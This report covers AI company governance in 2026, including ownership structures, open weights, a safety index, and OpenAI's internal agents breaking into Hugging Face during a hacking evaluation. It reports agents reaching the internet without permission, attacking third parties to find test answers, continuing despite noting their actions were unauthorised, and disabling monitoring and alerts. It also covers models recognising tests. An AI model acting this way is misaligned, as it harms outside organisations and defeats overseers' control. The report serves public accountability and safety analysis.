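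The companies' requests to governments are also rather vague. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds varied proposals without clear rules.

### xAI: a founder who can change the rules

Musk's company xAI made a formal commitment to the public and dropped it about a year later, according to evidence the Future of Life Institute (2026) compiled for the index. xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023. In April it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it.

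xAI's status as a benefit corporation ended in May 2024, but the company continued to describe itself as one in court from November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, until at least May 2025. Even specialists missed the change, and an earlier evidence sheet from Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in July 2025. According to the sheet, Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission, whereas Delaware's PBC law gives its attorney general no such right. On paper, xAI's first structure therefore exposed it to more public enforcement than the law that governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial companies, although xAI could end this exposure by amending its charter.

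In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Fan and Nguyen trace xAI's original structure, like Anthropic's, to concerns about AI safety. They propose that AI companies create board-level safety committees. Such a committee could help where directors are reasonably independent, but would do little where one shareholder can replace the whole board.

Musk has since combined xAI with his other businesses. In March 2025, xAI bought X, his social network, and in February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX sold shares to the public that June. Before the sale, the press reported that Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of the votes. Only an enormous sale of ordinary shares would have ended his voting majority, so other shareholders almost certainly can't outvote him.

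Suing Musk may also be difficult. SpaceX is a Texas company, and since 2025 Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. If a company worth $1 trillion set the minimum at 3%, shareholders would need $30 billion of stock to sue, compared with $2 million at a listed Delaware PBC.

Governments are better placed to overrule Musk. In January 2026, users were making sexualised images of real people, including children, with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. No one outside the company knows whether its directors would have acted without this pressure. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking its published danger thresholds to release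 decisions.

Founder control can also favour caution. In September, Musk joined Dario Amodei and Sam Altman in saying that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Musk could slow his own company without persuading a trust, a foundation or a majority of other investors, though he could reverse the decision just as easily.

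### DeepSeek: a private company under Chinese law

Liang founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and made AGI its stated goal. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the research. Chinese company records that journalists examined in early 2025 showed that he controlled about 84% of the company, which at that time had taken no money from outside investors. Liang could therefore pay for AGI research without answering to a parent company or large investors, an independence that DeepMind's founders had given up and OpenAI's never had.

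He does have to answer to the Chinese state, which can influence him without owning shares. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in China may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. It must also remove illegal content, retrain the model if necessary and report the matter to the authorities.

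These powers are broad, but they don't amount to a safety policy for AGI. The 2023 rules mostly cover what chatbots tell the Chinese public, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to that public. They would not clearly require DeepSeek to test whether a new model could hack into foreign hospitals' computers. The state could probably stop a release, but it might also want the model for itself, and outsiders would be unlikely to learn of either decision. According to the index, US officials have accused DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers of supporting China's military, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

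DeepSeek has published no safety framework. The index's reviewers criticised it for leaving the safety of highly advanced AI to the government, and described complete deference to official guidance as "complete passivity".

### Why open weights change the policy question

DeepSeek is best known for giving its models away. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, which competed with OpenAI's best at the time, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer.

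A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back if something goes wrong. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic could comply because its customers used the model through a service it controlled. If it had published the weights, the order would have shut down Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy running. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's trust and Alphabet's board can decide whether to publish weights, but they would all face the same limit afterward.

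Testing also becomes harder. With a hosted model, the developer can block dangerous requests, ban a user or fix a weakness it discovers later. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the filters and train the model further to stop it refusing. Before publishing the hospital model, a careful developer would therefore have to test what it could do after a hostile expert had spent weeks altering it, and guess what it might do with next year's better tools.

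After a release, governments can still order websites to stop distributing the weights, forbid businesses to use the model and prosecute people who misuse it. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so governments could ask cloud companies to refuse to run them. These measures would reduce the number of users but would probably not stop a well-funded criminal group or another state.

Some evidence suggests that open models currently behave less safely. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how safely leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This doesn't show that openness caused the poor results, since developers of open models may have spent less on safety and might do equally badly with a hosted product.

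There are strong arguments for openness. Researchers can examine an open model's inner workings and check a company's statements about it without the company's permission. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. The hospital's security staff can also use it to find weak points before an attacker does. Altman has warned that a few companies may come to control superintelligence, and widely available models are one way to limit their power.

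Publishing a model's weights adds little danger if existing models already give an attacker nearly the same help. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended watching for risks instead. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but frontier models have since become far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The argument that publishing adds little danger is now stronger for open models that trail the frontier than for one that leads it.

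Openness also spreads power less than its supporters sometimes suggest. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, published in *Truthout*, Scott (2026) argues that two rival industry letters point towards the same future. Publishing a model's weights lets others use and adapt it, but does not give them the chips and data to train the next one.

A developer could get many of the benefits of open weights with less risk by first offering a model as a hosted service, then publishing the weights some months later if no serious problem appeared. Researchers and small businesses would have to wait for the weights, but the developer could still withdraw the model during the period when people know least about it.

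### Does structure change conduct?

If foundations and trusts work, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from companies without them. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, tested this idea in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a guest report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' practices. Because OpenAI has changed its structure, she can also compare structures over time.

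Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. She says this is because AI needs a great deal of capital. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the abstract of her report *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque argues that mission-protecting structures cannot withstand this pressure and that stock market listings will make it worse. She sees one advantage in listings, because securities law and shareholder activism give outsiders new ways to hold companies to their promises.

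Some of the companies' recent conduct supports her view. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Google DeepMind's founders had made such a ban a condition of the sale to Google. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that *The Intercept* sued to obtain.

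The same four companies in the index also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some said they might consider what competitors were doing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them.

Google DeepMind weakened its promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, even though Alphabet is very profitable and can pay for much of the research itself. If the need for capital were the main problem, Google DeepMind should have found its promises easier to keep than the other two did. Competition may explain more, since a rich company can also fear falling behind.

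*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the greatest threat to private AI companies' missions may come from groups around the company rather than from its shareholders. OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits this well, because employees' threat to leave did much to defeat the board. A structure that protects directors only from investors would not have helped.

According to the index, Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That decision is hard to explain by market pressure alone. Anthropic's legal structure may have made it easier to refuse, but its founders might have refused anyway, or they might have worried about losing employees.

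The index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six fields, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the fields they knew best. They could weight the indicators within each field as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A.

| Company | Foundation or trust | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade |
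|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | No | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

(One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

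In the table, companies with similar structures can differ as much as companies with different ones. Alphabet and Meta are both ordinary corporations whose founders hold most of the votes, yet Google DeepMind scores 0.69 points higher than Meta, a slightly larger gap than the one between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Structure may still matter, since the two companies with special bodies, Anthropic and OpenAI, come first, but OpenAI is only 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind.

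The scores are also partly circular. Legal structure is one of the four governance indicators, so Anthropic and OpenAI can earn points for having a foundation or trust even if it does nothing. The institute's separate scores for whistleblowing policies don't have this problem. Out of 10, Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, so there is no sign here that a foundation or trust leads to better protection for employees. Meta received 4.7, xAI 1.0 and DeepSeek nothing.

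Low scores may reflect missing information as well as bad practice. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute could not verify what the others told it. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. For example, companies can gain credit for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence before it is safe. One of the seven graders founded Encode, whose staff helped write Not For Private Gain's critical audit of OpenAI. The grades still have some value, but small differences between companies don't mean much.

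Even with perfect scores, there are too few companies to tell whether a foundation or trust changes how a company behaves. Only two have one, and people who worry about AI safety are more likely to create one. Anthropic's founders might have run a cautious company under any legal form, so their concern about safety could explain both its structure and its conduct. Similar conduct across companies does not prove that these structures are useless either, because OpenAI might have behaved worse without its Foundation.

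The public may never learn that a check on a company has worked. If a trustee privately persuaded Anthropic's managers to drop a risky product, Lévesque and the index's graders might not hear of it. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only through Musk's lawsuit.

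## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: harm done during research

An attack on another company is harder to hide than a danger that was averted. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the attack.

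### Ten days before OpenAI noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it puts on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Many agents already had the right answer but carried on because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

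| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees that an agent in training has reached the internet without permission |
| July 4–5 | Agents' activity knocks out an internal OpenAI service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents get back onto the internet during new tests |
| July 9 | An agent breaks into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
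| From July 10 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 13–19 | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own research systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents also copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

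Accounts differ on who alerted whom. OpenAI says its own alert uncovered the activity and that it then notified Hugging Face. California, which has sued OpenAI, says the company claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises OpenAI's first statement as saying that each company's security team noticed the activity on its own systems before the two got in touch. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. In all of these accounts, Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it.

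OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. It admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what the other team had observed in May. Some of the agents also wrote in their reasoning that they were probably going too far. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. A person or program reading that text at the time might have raised the alarm. OpenAI has since devoted much more computing power to monitoring its models' reasoning.

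OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model, delayed some training runs, isolated its tests more strictly and asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems.

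Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but added that no company working in secret would solve AI safety. State officials applied most of the legal pressure. Alabama opened an inquiry, and 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. It had not, but the mistake is understandable because officials are used to products that do harm after they reach the market.

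### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The foundation is a charity whose restructuring Bonta had agreed not to oppose a year earlier. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days. He says it was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. He also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information. According to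 the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide details.

His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state has to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. To prove fraud, the state would have to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public. It would not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. OpenAI's explanation that its leaders had not understood the warning signs might help it less than one would expect, because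 a company can mislead people by saying its tests are under control even if it believes they are.

The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. California law defines a nuisance broadly as something that harms health or interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and connect it to OpenAI's conduct. This may be the harder claim, because the best-documented attack hit one company and its users. Bonta argues that almost anything that relies on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk next time. OpenAI could reply that a risk is not yet an interference, or that its new safeguards have ended any nuisance.

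Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law did not fit the sale of a lawful product. That objection is weaker here, because nuisance law developed around activities that affect the neighbours, such as a factory giving off smoke, and an experiment that escapes onto the internet is arguably closer to that kind of activity than to the sale of a product.

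Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for the return of money that people and organisations lost, and for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court counted each time a deceptive statement reached a member of the public, a million instances would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. California courts have sometimes counted this way, and Johnson & Johnson ended up owing about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic implants. But for a company worth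 more than a trillion dollars, an order to change how it tests models may matter more than any likely penalty.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing such incidents, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

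Anthropic's experience supports OpenAI's point about its competitors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Harm can also occur when a government runs the test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

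These cases suggest that the models' behaviour is an industry-wide problem, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI overlooked weeks of warnings while telling the public it was in control. Critics are also concerned about staffing. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on dangerous capabilities, just before the attack.

### Who pays when a test goes wrong

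California is suing on behalf of the public. Victims who want compensation would generally have to bring their own claims, and existing law doesn't fit an accident like this well. Suppose the agents had instead broken into a hospital's network, and the hospital had to cancel operations for a week.

The main US computer crime statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and victims can sometimes sue under it. But no one at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack. The hospital would have a better chance with a negligence claim. It would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care and that this had caused the damage, and OpenAI would have most of the evidence. A court could instead treat such tests like blasting with explosives, where a company must usually pay for the damage however careful it was, but it is unclear whether any court would do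 so.

Other losses would probably go uncompensated. A catering firm that lost a week's orders because the hospital was closed would struggle to recover the money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not claim in negligence for the income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. An attack on a company as widely used as Hugging Face could cause many losses of this kind.

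### Rules for products and rules for dangerous research

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, which they say has harmed children and given dangerous medical advice. Those suits concern a product that people chose to use, and rules for narrow AI are mostly written for such products too. New York City, for example, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Checking a hiring tool before use makes sense because it can't reject anyone until an employer starts using it.

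Medical devices are a partial exception. In the United States, a developer often needs approval before testing a risky new device on patients, and the patients must normally agree to take part. These rules protect people in the study, but Hugging Face and its users were not part of OpenAI's test, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted the risk.

High-containment biology is a closer comparison, because a laboratory that studies a deadly virus endangers people who have no part in the research. An American laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus must first register with the federal government, which inspects the site. The FBI screens everyone who will have access. The laboratory must have written plans for safety, security and accidents, and report any release immediately.

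| | Automated hiring tool in New York City | US laboratory with Ebola virus | Frontier model under internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the main duties begin | Before an employer uses it | Before the virus arrives | Mostly at release, with some earlier duties on the largest developers |
| Outside check before work starts | Independent bias audit | Registration, inspection and staff screening | No outside approval needed |
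| Reporting an accident | No special duty | Immediate report of any release | European and Californian law require reports of some incidents |

Licensing does not prevent every accident. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. But safety inspectors had the legal power to enter the site, and they published their findings about five weeks after the outbreak began. OpenAI's account of the attack also took about five weeks, but OpenAI wrote it itself and held most of the evidence. California says it was still trying to get basic information in November.

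Biology's rules would need some changes to suit AI. The American rules cover a list of viruses, bacteria and toxins, and a laboratory knows in advance whether it will receive one. An AI company learns what a new model can do partly by running the dangerous test, so a regulator would probably have to assume that any model near the frontier might be hazardous. That would burden experiments that turn out to be harmless. Delays would also do harm, because companies run these tests to find out what safeguards a model needs.

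Even so, one idea from laboratory safety would have been useful in July. After an unexplained failure, the people running an experiment should not restart it until someone else has found the cause. OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service and resumed testing within four days of the outage. If it had needed approval from someone who had also seen the May observations, it might not have resumed so soon.

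### What outsiders can check

The public found out about the Hugging Face attack because it reached another company. If an unreleased model misbehaves only inside its developer's own systems, even the developer may not find out. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

Outside reviewers can help, but their assessments are incomplete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ended on March 16, eight weeks before the first event in OpenAI's timeline of the incident. The report could not have covered the model that led the attack, because OpenAI began training it in May or June.

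METR later reviewed Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models that existed in mid-July, including an internal-only system called Model 2. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

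METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is not very reassuring, because the models keep getting more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and badly at other times, so its results would look much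 like those of a safe model.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how easily a company can miss one. It scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four cases of unauthorised access. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, when it was preparing transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that the first scan had missed. The outside review thus helped before METR had read anything, because it made Anthropic look again. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

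In November METR published two further reviews of Anthropic, based on much more internal data.

| METR's review | What METR saw | What Anthropic cut | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (October) | Internal version of the risk report | Nothing | Risk probably low, but the evidence is inadequate |
| Risks from automated research (November) | Internal report and extensive other data | Some material, with METR describing any cuts that mattered | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |
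| Speed-up of AI research (November) | Extensive internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate |

The second row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and the third from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's greater access did not make its work easier for others to check. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to show it the full report. In a letter to the committee on the company's behalf, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explained that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to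 verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race between companies worse. But the public and Parliament then have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that they cannot see and that Anthropic selected.

Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they rarely make claims precise enough to be proved false. An inspector in a virus laboratory can check the air filters against a standard, but no one has a settled method for measuring whether an AI model would try to escape human control. A company's training may also have simply taught its models to do well on the tests.

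### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and says its work requires a high degree of trust.

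The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

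Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation. OpenAI has good reasons for such rules, because details of an attack could help someone repeat it. But it has not said publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was a fair response. Even if it was fair, other employees may now tell METR less, which matters because a reviewer who sees only selected documents needs people inside the company to point out what is missing.

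## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026: can one company slow down?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic had no such incident, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei also called for laws that would slow every leading developer, because he doubts one company can do much alone.

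### What Anthropic delayed and what continues

The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei described two other limits in the same essay, including a separate pause in releases that has no fixed end. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, confuses this pause with the pretraining delay and treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

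| Measure | What stops | Until when | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | January at the earliest, and later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety | Smaller-scale research |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic's filters against misuse are good enough | Sale of current models |
| Waiting period (an experiment) | Use of each new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days after training | The same research with older models, and other uses of the new one |

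Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had already delayed the release of its Mythos model by four months.

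The training delay goes further than Amodei had promised in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and companies coordinate the pace of AI, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have people inside the company.

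The delay also seems to conflict with the October prospectus, which Mowshowitz read as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. The two are compatible if the prospectus was about slowdowns that would leave Anthropic permanently behind. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. A company can delay training by six weeks and remain competitive, but it is much less clear whether it could do so after a year's delay.

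### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

In June Anthropic warned that slowing alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that two companies will share $100 billion in profit next year. If they move at the same speed, each earns $50 billion. If one slows down alone, it earns $20 billion and its rival earns $80 billion.

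Racing also makes a serious accident more likely. Suppose each company's managers estimate their expected cost from an accident at $60 billion if both companies race, $35 billion if only one does and $10 billion if neither does. Subtracting these costs from the profits gives the following results, in billions of dollars.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 40, B: 40 | A: −15, B: 45 |
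| **A races** | A: 45, B: −15 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Both companies would much rather slow down together than race. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets $45 billion by racing instead of $40 billion, and if B races, A loses $10 billion by racing instead of $15 billion. The same is true for B, so both race, and each ends up $50 billion worse off than if they had both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

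Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose the companies promise to slow down and check on each other every three months. If B cheats, it gains for one quarter, then A finds out and starts racing too. B makes about $4 billion that year, instead of the $40 billion it would have made by keeping its promise. If A could not detect the cheating, B would make the full $45 billion. This is why evaluators come first in Amodei's plan. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's own safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

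A company can also slow down first and see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends a pause that ends if competitors ignore it. In the example, if A slows down for three months and B keeps racing, A's result for the year falls only from −10 to about −11. If B joins in after three months, A's result rises to about 26. The attempt is worthwhile if A thinks the chance that B will join is more than about 1 in 30. In practice, the chance would have to be higher, since customers who leave during those three months may not come back. Irving also sees a practical difficulty, because the company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies are not used to doing.

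A company with a lead loses less by slowing down. If A were far enough ahead to keep its $50 billion while slowing alone, it would get 15 instead of −10. But slowing down uses up the lead, and Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay takes up a large part of such a lead. In September he had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but no company has a lead that long.

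An outside rule can work even if neither company trusts the other. If a government fined any company that raced $10 billion, A would get 35 instead of 45 by racing alone, and −20 instead of −10 if both raced. A would then do better by slowing down, whether or not the other company raced. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. A US law would not bind a Chinese developer, so the same problem could arise between countries.

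Any such rule must be based on something measurable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such limits would help, but less than other proposals, because developers could get around them. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would do badly at predicting ordinary text and so appear weaker than it was.

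The result also depends on how much danger managers see. If they raised all three accident estimates by half, A would do better by slowing down even if B raced (about −33, compared with −40 if A raced too). The mathematician Olle Häggström takes roughly this view in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

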